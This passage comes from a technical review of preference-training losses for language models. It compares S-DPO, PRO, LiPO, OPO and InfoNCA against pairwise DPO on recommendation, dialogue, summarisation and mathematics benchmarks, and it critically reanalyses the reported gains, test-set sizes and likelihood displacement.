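| LastFM | 1,220 | 4,606 | 0.4508 | 0.6628 | 47.03% |

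These gains come from comparing two whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the loss. LLaRA attaches a vector from a conventional recommender to each title, phases these vectors in gradually during training, and never trains on negatives. Chen and colleagues use text alone and add three epochs of preference training. Unlike earlier methods, they compute the loss only on item titles, which they found effective. Pairwise DPO with a single negative has the same changes and already beats LLaRA on every dataset, with 0.4947 on MovieLens, 0.6381 on Goodreads and 0.6342 on LastFM.

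A further problem with the LastFM gain is that S-DPO and the baselines seem to have been tested on different cases. The baseline hit ratios for MovieLens and LastFM match those in Liao and colleagues' LLaRA paper to four decimal places, so Chen and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Both papers describe 1,220 LastFM sequences split 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data, which leaves 122 for testing. The language-model scores in the LLaRA paper are multiples of 1/122, but S-DPO's valid ratio of 0.9992 cannot be, because a single invalid answer out of 122 would lower the ratio to 0.9918. Most of the LastFM scores that Chen and colleagues obtained themselves fit a test set of about 2,495 cases.

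Their experiments with other base models also suggest that most of the 47% gain would be there without any preference training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, LLaMA 1 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, scored 0.5980 on LastFM, far above the 0.4508 that LLaRA scored with Llama 2. On MovieLens, where the two papers' test sets appear to match, LLaMA 1 with the same fine-tuning scored only 0.3895, well below LLaRA. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from a difference in test data or in fine-tuning.

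### What more negatives add and what the softmax adds

The published version of the paper has a better comparison. It holds the base model and the data fixed and adds a version of DPO with three negatives, which corresponds to winner-against-each training. Comparing DPO with one negative and with three shows the effect of more negatives, while comparing three-negative DPO with S-DPO, which also uses three, shows the effect of the softmax. The table also gives the size of each test set, inferred from the scores, and the approximate number of test cases behind each gain.

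| Dataset | Test cases | DPO, 1 negative | DPO, 3 negatives | S-DPO, 3 negatives | Gain from more negatives | Gain from the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | about 2,495 | 0.6342 | 0.6413 | 0.6477 | 0.71 points (18 cases) | 0.64 points (16 cases) |
| MovieLens | 95 | 0.4947 | 0.4947 | 0.5263 | none | 3.16 points (3 cases) |
| Goodreads | about 602 | 0.6381 | 0.6628 | 0.6661 | 2.47 points (15 cases) | 0.33 points (2 cases) |

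A tenth of the 943 MovieLens sequences is 94 or 95, and the scores match 47/95 and 50/95 to four decimals. The softmax's seemingly largest gain therefore amounts to three films. Over all three datasets, two extra negatives added about 33 correct answers out of some 3,190 (roughly one percentage point), and the softmax added about 21 more (roughly two-thirds of a point).

Part of the softmax's gain comes from fewer invalid answers. On MovieLens, DPO with three negatives gave five invalid answers and S-DPO gave one, so S-DPO had four more valid answers, and it had three more correct ones. Among valid answers only, the hit ratio on MovieLens is 52.2% for DPO and 53.2% for S-DPO. On Goodreads it is 66.9% for both. S-DPO keeps most of its lead only on LastFM, with 64.9% against 64.4%. Avoiding invalid answers is useful in a recommender, but it differs from ranking the candidates, which is what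 the softmax is supposed to improve.

The differences are also not clearly larger than chance would produce. Even if S-DPO and three-negative DPO gave different results on only three MovieLens cases, with S-DPO right on all of them, chance would favor the same model in all three one time in four. Any further disagreement between the models would make the evidence weaker. On LastFM, a net gain of 16 cases is significant at the usual 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 66 of the 2,495 cases. Two separately trained models that each miss more than a third of the answers probably disagree more often than that. LastFM also has about twice as many test cases as user sequences, so several cases probably come from the same user and are not independent.

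The full gain from one-negative DPO to S-DPO is better supported. It is about 34 cases on LastFM and 17 on Goodreads, and it would pass the same test even if the models disagreed on 12% of the cases. There is therefore reasonable evidence that several negatives help on this task, but only weak evidence that they help more inside a softmax than in separate pairs.

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In an earlier version of the paper, the main table's caption called the improvement significant, with p far below 0.05, but did not name the test. The version published at NeurIPS drops this claim from the caption. Its reproducibility checklist still refers to p-values for that table, but the table contains none.

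Chen and colleagues tried S-DPO with three and with five negatives for their main results, and report 0.6609 on Goodreads. In the controlled comparison, S-DPO with three negatives scores 0.6661 and DPO with three negatives scores 0.6628. The two S-DPO scores differ by 0.52 points, more than the 0.33 points between S-DPO and DPO in the controlled comparison, and the main S-DPO result is below the DPO score. The two S-DPO scores may differ because of the number of negatives or because they come from different runs. Either way, a gap of 0.33 points on Goodreads is too small to rank the two losses.

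The paper describes S-DPO more cautiously here than in its abstract, as reaching "comparable performance with fewer training steps". Fewer steps would be a good reason to prefer S-DPO even at equal accuracy, but it also means that the two methods differ in the number of updates as well as in the loss.

### Other base models

The published version repeats the experiment with three other base models but omits the three-negative version of DPO. Mistral 7B is about the size of Llama 2 7B, and Pythia 2.8B is much smaller.

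| Dataset | Base model | Fine-tuning only | DPO, 1 negative | S-DPO, 3 negatives | S-DPO, 8 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | LLaMA 1 7B | 0.5980 | 0.6084 | 0.6285 | 0.6365 |
| LastFM | Mistral 7B | 0.7828 | 0.7415 | 0.7679 | 0.7820 |
| LastFM | Pythia 2.8B | 0.1611 | 0.1896 | 0.1948 | 0.2200 |
| MovieLens | LLaMA 1 7B | 0.3895 | 0.3789 | 0.4526 | 0.4526 |
| MovieLens | Mistral 7B | 0.4211 | 0.4421 | 0.4421 | 0.4947 |
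| MovieLens | Pythia 2.8B | 0.1053 | 0.1271 | 0.1271 | 0.1474 |

S-DPO with eight negatives beats one-negative DPO in all six rows, and with three negatives it wins four and ties two. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference in the table, even though the rows share test cases. But there is no multi-negative DPO result to compare against, so the gains could come entirely from the extra negatives.

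Chen and colleagues write that S-DPO "consistently outperformed" the ordinary language-modelling loss used in fine-tuning, but the Mistral results on LastFM contradict this. Fine-tuning alone scored 0.7828. Pairwise DPO lowered that by 4.1 points, and S-DPO with eight negatives lowered it only slightly. A model that already picks the right artist 78% of the time may have little to learn from random negatives, and updates at a fixed learning rate can make it worse. The choice of base model also matters far more than the choice of loss. Replacing LLaMA 1 with Mistral raised the fine-tuned LastFM score by 18.5 points.

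### Varying the number of negatives and β

On LastFM, Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 negatives at β = 1. They report that the hit ratio kept improving with more negatives, and they stopped at 15 for lack of time and computing power. Part of the improvement may come from the larger gradient weight of longer lists. Beyond three negatives, the sweep has no runs that compare the winner with each negative separately, so it doesn't show whether the softmax becomes more or less useful on longer lists.

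It makes sense that more negatives help here, because they make training more like the test. At test time the model picks one title from a list of about 20, and the training negatives come from the same kind of list. With one negative, each update compares only two of the listed titles, while with 15 it covers most of the list. Chat models aren't used this way, since users don't give them 20 complete answers and ask for the best.

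Chen and colleagues tested β values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 with three negatives. Low values gave low hit and valid ratios, which they attribute to the preference signal overwhelming what the model had learned in fine-tuning. Very high values kept the model too close to the reference to learn the ranking. They used β = 1 for all their main experiments. They varied β and the number of negatives separately, but β also affects how unevenly S-DPO weights the negatives, so the best β for three negatives may not be the best for 15.

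Many chat experiments use β = 0.1, one of the values at the low end of this sweep. This value can suit long answers but be too low for titles, because titles have far fewer tokens. At β = 0.1, a lead of 2 in implicit reward requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20. Over a 300-token answer, that averages 0.07 per token, or a 7% change in each token's relative probability. Over a six-token title, it averages 3.3 per token, or a factor of 28. Training until such leads appear on titles would distort the model badly, and invalid answers are a likely result.

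### Likelihood displacement

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it falls whenever the rejected response's log-probability drops more than the preferred one's. If, at β = 1, the preferred response's log-probability drops by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, the difference is 4 and the loss is only 0.018. But the preferred response now has only 14% of its original probability. The probability that both responses lost goes to text outside the training pair.

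A preferred title that starts with a probability of 0.6 can gain at most 0.51 in log-probability before reaching certainty, while a rejected title's log-probability can fall without limit. Once the preferred title has little room left to rise, its lead has to grow almost entirely by lowering the probabilities of the rejected titles. This can easily lower the preferred title's probability too if the model represents them similarly.

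*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this effect in theory and experiment and shows that it can be severe. Probability can move from a preferred response to one with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. The problem arises mainly when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. The paper measures this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which it derives from the model's internal representations. In its experiments, removing examples with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of safety.

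The abstract of an earlier version of the S-DPO paper claimed that the method improved recommendations "while mitigating the data likelihood decline issue of DPO". This decline is also called likelihood displacement. The published abstract replaces the claim with "providing better rewards for preferred items", and the main text mentions only a "potential" to mitigate the problem. The research group's web page for the paper still has the older abstract.

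Both versions support the claim with the same kind of plot, which tracks the implicit reward of the preferred item during training on LastFM. This is the right quantity to track because a value below zero means the item has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. S-DPO's curve rises throughout. The earlier version says DPO "struggles to increase" the reward on all three datasets, while the published one says S-DPO's increase is "more significant and stable". If DPO with one negative raises the reward more slowly but does not push it below zero, these experiments show no displacement for S-DPO to fix, and the published version's softer wording fits the evidence better.

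A short calculation shows what to expect from extra negatives. Write g for the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η on a single prompt, the winner's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_p\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,w\Big(\lVert g_p\rVert^2-\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\;g_p\cdot g_i\Big)$$

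where w is the overall weight and s_i the share of negative i, as in the S-DPO gradient. The winner loses probability when the weighted average of its similarities to the negatives, g_p · g_i, exceeds its similarity to itself.

Suppose three negatives have similarities of 1.3, 0.2 and 0.1 times ‖g_p‖². A pair with the closest negative lowers the winner's probability. S-DPO with equal shares raises it, because the average similarity is 0.53. Pairwise DPO's steps have the same average direction, though, because it draws its negative at random and uses each of the three a third of the time. S-DPO's larger weight at the start of training would by itself make the winner's reward rise faster. Either a run of one-negative DPO with a higher learning rate or a reward curve for DPO with three negatives would have tested this explanation.

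Using several negatives protects against displacement in S-DPO while their shares are fairly even, but this protection can weaken later in training if most of the share shifts to a hard negative that resembles the winner. For example, if the closest negative becomes the hardest and its share grows to 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, the average similarity rises to 1.07 and the winner's probability falls.

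### From item titles to long answers

Recommending from a candidate list also limits where probability can go when training lowers it elsewhere. On LastFM, 99.8% of the answers from S-DPO with three negatives name one of the candidates, so the titles on the list must hold nearly all of the model's probability. When training lowers the probability of some titles, the probability of the others, including the winner, has to rise. With 15 negatives, only a handful of other candidates remain to take a share. In open-ended conversation, the model can move probability to any text, including text worse than every response in the training list. The rising reward curves are therefore the S-DPO result least likely to hold for chat models.

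Chat is also harder because answers to the same question often repeat the same facts in the same order, whereas two random artists usually have little in common. *Unintentional Unalignment* finds that displacement is worst when responses are similar, and a longer list of such answers adds more negatives that resemble the preferred one.

The labels also differ between recommendation and question answering. A user's next choice is a definite winner, and randomly sampled items are mostly poor matches, so adding more of them introduces few false negatives. Four competent answers to a question may all be acceptable, and their ranking may depend on who judges them. Treating three of them as negatives adds comparisons that are less informative than those with three random titles, and some that are wrong.

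The loss and its gradient do carry over to chat, because they are the same for a six-token title and a long essay. Several negatives beat one across four base models, so the same is a reasonable starting hypothesis for chat. Testing it requires ranked lists of full-length answers and a version of pairwise DPO that uses all of the same answers.

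## Training on the whole ranking: PRO and LiPO

When a judge has ranked every response to a prompt, S-DPO uses only which one ranked first. The full-ranking loss uses the whole order by summing a series of top-1 softmax losses. The first term compares the best response with all the others. Each later term drops the previous best response and compares the next best with those ranked below it, so the last term is a pairwise DPO loss on the two worst responses.

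Two early papers tested this loss on open-ended text. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month after the DPO paper, built a method called PRO around the loss and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss with several other ranking losses on models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, though the models are now old.

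### What each loss asks of a middling response

Number the responses from best to worst, and let p_k(m) be the softmax probability of response m when responses k to K remain. Response m is a candidate in terms 1 to m and wins term m. The upward push on its implicit reward is therefore

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}}{\partial \hat r_m}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k(m)$$

The 1 is the number of times each response wins. The sum is the number of wins the model predicts for it, given which responses remained at each stage. Training therefore raises a response's score if it is too low for the response's place in the ranking, and lowers it if it is too high.

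With four responses and equal implicit rewards, as at the start of training, the pushes are:

| Loss | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (best and worst) | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Top-1 softmax loss | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Full-ranking loss | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| All-pairs training, summed | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

The top-1 loss lowers the runner-up just as much as it lowers the worst response, even if the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner. The full-ranking loss raises the runner-up and barely changes the third response. All-pairs training also raises the runner-up, but by less relative to the winner than the full-ranking loss does, and it clearly lowers the third response.

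The pushes in all-pairs training are symmetric between the top and bottom of the list, while the full-ranking loss puts 93% of its downward push on the last response, because that response loses every stage and few others share the push in the late stages. With eight responses, the list length in most of the experiments below, the full-ranking loss raises the top five and puts 65% of the downward push on the eighth. All-pairs training raises the top four and puts 44% on the eighth. A mistake about which response is worst therefore matters more under the full-ranking loss.

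These pushes change as the model learns. If the runner-up's implicit reward has risen to 2 while the other three are still at zero, its expected wins are 0.71 in the first stage and 0.79 in the second. The total of 1.50 exceeds its one actual win, so the full-ranking loss now pushes the runner-up down by 0.50. Under this loss, a middling response's target depends on the rest of the list, whereas the top-1 loss lowers every negative throughout training.

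### PRO on dialogue

PRO uses the full-ranking formula with a different reward. In place of the implicit reward, Song and colleagues use the average log-probability per token of a response, with no reference policy. They also add a supervised loss on the top response, so the model keeps learning to write it. When a reward model has scored the responses, the size of the score gaps enters the loss too. Let ℓ_i be the average log-probability of response i, g_ki the gap between the scores of responses k and i, and g_k the largest of these gaps for response k. The loss for a list of K responses is

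$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\,g_k\ell_k}}{e^{\,g_k\ell_k}+\sum_{i>k}e^{\,g_{ki}\ell_i}}+0.05\,(K-1)^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Song and colleagues express each gap as a temperature equal to one divided by the gap. They intend the loss to penalize a response lightly if it is only slightly worse than the current winner and heavily if it is much worse.

The formula penalizes worse responses more heavily only when the gaps are small. The push on a negative response is proportional to g·exp(gℓ), where g is the gap and ℓ is that response's average log-probability, which is always below zero. A large gap therefore multiplies the push but also shrinks the response's term in the softmax. When ℓ is −1, the product is 0.30 for a gap of 0.5, 0.37 for 1 and 0.15 for 3. If the reward model's scores are spread widely, the worst response can get a lighter penalty than a mediocre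 one.

The experiments used HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two responses. To make longer lists of responses, Song and colleagues added answers from other models, such as Alpaca 7B (a LLaMA model fine-tuned at Stanford to follow instructions) and ChatGPT, and ranked them all with a reward model. They trained LLaMA 7B on each version of the dataset and scored its answers from 0 to 100 with a second reward model. RRHF, one of the baselines, applies a hinge loss to all pairs in the list.

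| Training lists | Fine-tuning on the best response | RRHF | DPO | PRO | PRO, first term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 responses, ranked by people | 48.83 | 52.25 | 52.75 | 55.35 | same as PRO |
| 3 responses, one from Alpaca | 57.66 | 55.39 | 59.27 | 58.72 | 58.11 |
| 3 responses, one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 63.12 | 64.10 | 67.97 | 67.75 |

PRO leads DPO by 2.6 points when each list has two responses. Ranking two responses is the same as comparing a pair, so this lead must come from PRO's other changes, such as the supervised term and the length-normalised reward. When a third response from Alpaca is added, DPO is slightly ahead, but when the third response comes from ChatGPT, PRO leads by 3.9 points. Comparing PRO with DPO therefore can't isolate the value of the ranking.

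The last column is more informative because it removes only PRO's terms after the first, which leaves a top-1 softmax loss. Using the rest of the ranking added 0.6 points with Alpaca's answers and 0.2 with ChatGPT's. With three responses, the only extra information is which of the two negatives is better, so a small gain is unsurprising. Song and colleagues report no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

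Lengthening the lists to five responses also generally raised scores. Adding more than one answer from Alpaca helped little, while each extra ChatGPT answer improved the result. Variety helped too. In lists of four, including one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than including two from Alpaca.

This improvement may not come only from longer lists, because two other things change as the list grows. The weight of the supervised term rises from 0.05 for two responses to 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five, and the best response improves when a strong model contributes to the list. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best response alone gained 15 points when ChatGPT's answers were added to the data, more than PRO's 12.6. ChatGPT scored 68.48, just above the best PRO model, so much of the improvement probably came from imitating ChatGPT's better answers.

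The other ablations show the risk of using a ranking loss without an anchor. When Song and colleagues removed both the supervised term and the temperatures, the reward fell to 46.17 on pairs and to 32.33 and 43.16 on the two sets of three. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, fell from 21–24 to 2–7. The likely cause is likelihood displacement, because a plain softmax loss doesn't change when every average log-probability in the list falls by the same amount.

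Removing only one of the two safeguards reduced the reward much less. Song and colleagues suggest that the temperatures help by marking some negatives as nearly neutral. The formula offers another explanation. In a list of three or more, the winner's log-probability has the largest multiplier, so lowering all the log-probabilities equally reduces the winner's score most and raises the loss. If three responses start at −1 and the gaps are 2 and 0.5, the first term of the loss is 1.87, and it rises to 3.09 when all three drop to −2. In a list of two, both responses have the same multiplier, so an equal drop leaves the ranking loss unchanged. The results are consistent with this explanation. Without the supervised term, BLEU fell from 21.5 to 9.9 on pairs, but only from 22.1 to 18.3 and from 23.1 to 21.8 on lists of three.

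### LiPO and weighted pairs

Liu and colleagues treated preference training as learning to rank, the field that developed losses for ordering search results. This let them change only the loss while keeping the data and the reward fixed. All the methods in their study use DPO's implicit reward, with β = 0.05.

Their main experiments covered summarising Reddit posts and answering the helpfulness prompts in Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote eight responses, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every response with every other. Each response's label was its average probability of winning these comparisons, so the labels contained both the order of the responses and how far apart they were.

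The loss that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, comes from a method called LambdaLoss. It is all-pairs training with a weight on each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big)\right],\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ_i is the label of response i and τ_i its position when the current model sorts the list by implicit reward. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. The second is large when the positions are far apart, and a gap of one place counts for more near the top of the list than near the bottom. The product is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard score for search results, would change if the two responses swapped places.

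Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have labels 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model wrongly puts D first, followed by A, B and C. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

| Pair | Label gap | Positions in the model's order | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 0.8 | 2 and 1 | 0.293 | 34% |
| B over D | 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 0.222 | 26% |
| C over D | 0.4 | 4 and 1 | 0.195 | 23% |
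| A over C | 0.4 | 2 and 4 | 0.090 | 11% |
| A over B | 0.3 | 2 and 3 | 0.046 | 5% |
| B over C | 0.1 | 3 and 4 | 0.007 | 1% |

The three pairs that contain the misplaced response get 83% of the weight. The order of B and C, two middling responses with similar labels, hardly matters. The full-ranking loss doesn't depend on the size of the label gaps. Its second term compares B with C and D, and would be the same if C's label were 0.2. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists, one with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce likelihood treats them identically.

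The next table shows how often each of two judges preferred the trained model's answer to the reference text, in per cent. One judge is the reward model that labelled the training data, and the other is PaLM 2, a large Google model. The 95% intervals are roughly ±1 point.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-weighted softmax | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
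| Hinge loss on all pairs | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| All-pairs training | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Full-ranking loss | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

Weighted pairs beat Plackett-Luce likelihood in every column. The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than plain all-pairs training, and it was slightly worse on dialogue. The PaLM 2 columns deserve more trust than the reward-model columns, because Liu and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint of each run. In the PaLM 2 columns, LiPO-λ leads all-pairs training by 3.1 points on dialogue, which is well supported, and by 1.2 points on summaries, where the intervals overlap.

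Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries. They compared one answer from each of three models and preferred LiPO-λ on 40% of the posts, all-pairs training on 19% and the full-ranking loss on 16%, with no single favourite on the rest. On dialogue, they preferred them 27%, 20% and 20% of the time, respectively. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ still came first on both tasks in PaLM 2's evaluation, but it led all-pairs training by only 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

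In LiPO, the full-ranking likelihood loss only tied with the unweighted pairwise loss, which seems to conflict with Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's theorem that the full-ranking loss uses a ranking more efficiently. The theorem assumes that each ranking is a noisy draw from a Plackett-Luce model. LiPO's rankings come from sorting averaged scores, which removes much of that noise, so there may have been little efficiency to gain.

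The softmax loss that scored low in LiPO is different from S-DPO's top-1 loss, so its score is not a test of S-DPO. S-DPO trains the model to put all the probability on one winner, while LiPO's softmax loss spreads its target over all eight responses in proportion to their labels. If the reward model's two probabilities for each pair add up to one, the eight labels always sum to four, and no response can have a target share above 0.234. The upward push on the winner at the start of training is then at most 0.109, compared with 0.875 under the top-1 loss, and training stops widening the gap between the best and worst responses once it reaches about 2.7 in implicit reward. Liu and colleagues did not test the top-1 loss.

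LiPO-λ also uses the label values, while all-pairs training and the full-ranking loss use only their order. Liu and colleagues replaced each factor of the weight with a constant in turn, and both changes lowered the results, so the label gaps account for only part of the advantage. They also trained on OpenAssistant, where people ranked three responses to each prompt without scoring them. The win rates were 27.1% for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for all-pairs training and 23.5% for the full-ranking loss. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the gap between LiPO-λ and all-pairs training amounts to two or three answers.

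Longer lists helped most of the losses in LiPO, including all-pairs DPO, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily up to eight responses. Pairwise training can therefore also benefit from a longer list if it uses more than one pair.

### Later comparisons

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) is the most direct retest. They combined UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt with five from a Llama 3 8B model, scored them with a reward model and kept eight. They then trained Qwen2 0.5B and Mistral 7B with several losses, including their own, OPO, which optimises a smooth approximation of DCG divided by its best possible value. The figures below are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, in per cent. The four tests are AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and held-out prompts judged by each of two reward models.

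| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2 0.5B, mean of four tests | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (best and worst) | 57.95 | 57.09 | 74.75 | 67.38 |
| Winner-against-each training | 58.74 | 58.10 | 86.69 | 79.23 |
| All-pairs training | 57.23 | 58.68 | 82.79 | 78.25 |
| Full-ranking loss | 57.05 | 58.24 | 83.46 | 79.35 |
| LambdaLoss weights | 58.72 | 58.84 | 86.13 | 80.71 |
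| OPO | 61.64 | 60.17 | 87.54 | 80.85 |

On Mistral, training on the whole list in any of these ways beats training on a single pair by 11 to 13 points, while the list methods differ from one another by less than three. Zhao and colleagues chose β separately for the single-pair method, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But the value they chose, 0.01, was the smallest in their search range, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. On the much smaller Qwen model, using the whole list gains only one to three points.

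Weighted pairs again outperform the full-ranking loss on both models, but the margins are small. On Mistral, nearly half of the difference in the mean comes from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. On AlpacaEval, winner-against-each training beats both the full-ranking loss and all-pairs training on both models, although it ignores the order among the negatives. The comparison doesn't include a top-1 softmax loss, so it doesn't show whether S-DPO would do better still.

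Results were similar when the rankings came from votes on real answers. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on programming questions from Stack Exchange, where one question often has several answers of varying popularity. On PrefHit, a preference measure of their own, pairwise DPO scored 25.0%, DPO with the full-ranking loss 25.7%, PRO 30.3% and RRHF 33.0%. RRHF also beat PRO on their other three measures. Yang and colleagues conclude that list-wise ranking outperforms pairwise comparison, but they count RRHF as list-wise even though its hinge loss compares responses in pairs.

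In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, so the labels don't depend on a judge's taste. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight sampled answers per prompt to compare a new method, GraphDPO, with DPO, PRO and LiPO. Their DPO baseline uses only the best and worst answers. Their PRO baseline is a simplified version of GraphDPO, without the average log-probabilities and supervised term of the 2023 method. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over several runs.

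| Baseline | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
| "PRO", full ranking | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 | 68.84 ± 0.37 |
| LiPO | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |

LiPO has the highest average on all three tests, though its lead over the three baselines on programming is within the noise. The full ranking clearly beats a single pair only on school mathematics. Most of these labels fit the Plackett-Luce likelihood poorly, because an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. If five of the eight answers are right, a strict ranking still orders them, and the loss trains the model to prefer one correct answer to another for no reason.

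## Using scores as well as order: InfoNCA, MPO and group-based reinforcement learning

The full-ranking loss uses the order of a judge's scores but not the distances between them. Scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3 out of ten give the same ranking as 9, 3, 2.9 and 2.8, although the second-best response is good in the first list and poor in the second. With more than three responses, scoring each one also takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, since K responses need K scores but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons.

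LiPO-λ weights each pair of responses by the distance between their scores. InfoNCA instead turns the scores into target probabilities. Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) splits the list of responses at its average score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, weights each response by how far its score lies from the group's average.

### From scores to target probabilities

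Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derived InfoNCA from a guessing game. (They are a different team from the one that developed S-DPO.) Someone draws one response from the ideal policy π* and K − 1 from the reference policy, then shuffles them. If response i is the one from π*, the probability of the list is π*(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x) times the product of all K reference probabilities. That product is the same for every i, so by Bayes' rule the chance that i came from π* is proportional to the ratio. As in DPO, π* is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Writing u_i for the judge's score and α for a temperature, the ratio is exp(u_i/α)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, which leaves a softmax over scores:

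$$t_i=\frac{e^{u_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u_j/\alpha}}$$

These t_i are the targets. The model's own guess p_i is the softmax over implicit rewards, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}t_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

Training pushes response i up with strength t_i − p_i, its target probability minus its predicted probability. It stops when the two match, and each gap in implicit reward then equals the gap in scores divided by α. S-DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows.

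The temperature sets how much of the target goes to responses below the best. For the marks 9, 8, 6 and 3, the targets are:

| α | Mark 9 | Mark 8 | Mark 6 | Mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.33 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 3.33 | 0.433 | 0.320 | 0.176 | 0.071 |

As α approaches zero, all of the target probability goes to the highest-scoring response, and InfoNCA becomes the top-1 softmax loss. With two responses, this loss is the same as the pairwise DPO loss.

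Chen, He and colleagues used α = 0.01 by default, with scores from 0 to 10, so a lead of half a point makes the winner's target e⁵⁰ times the runner-up's. Unless two responses tie for first place, the default InfoNCA loss is therefore nearly identical to the S-DPO loss, and the main results are an early test of S-DPO on chat. They also tried values of the temperature α up to 3.33 and found that performance depended less on α than on β. This suggests that the sizes of the score gaps contained little useful information.

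### InfoNCA against pairs

Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. The single-pair baseline pairs the best response with one picked at random from the other three. The AlpacaEval column uses the original version of the test, on which all five models win about 90% of comparisons. For the last column, people compared models' answers to the MT-Bench questions with the single-pair model's answers.

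| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human win rate against one pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| Winner-against-each training | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| All-pairs training | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA beats the single pair in every column, but its advantage over winner-against-each training depends on the judge. GPT-4 favours InfoNCA on both automatic tests, by 0.41 points on MT-Bench and by about six of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The human raters slightly favoured winner-against-each training. Their percentages match whole counts out of 160 (two turns for each of 80 questions), so the difference is two judgements. Chance could move each rate by up to eight points. On the same questions, GPT-4 scores winner-against-each training below the single pair, while people preferred it 58%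 of the time.

The paper's explanation for the weaker results of the pair methods is theoretical. InfoNCA provably converges on the ideal policy, and combinations of pairs do not. This explanation doesn't fit the default settings. With α and β both at 0.01, each extra point of score would multiply a response's probability by e^10,000 at convergence, and no training run approaches such a policy.

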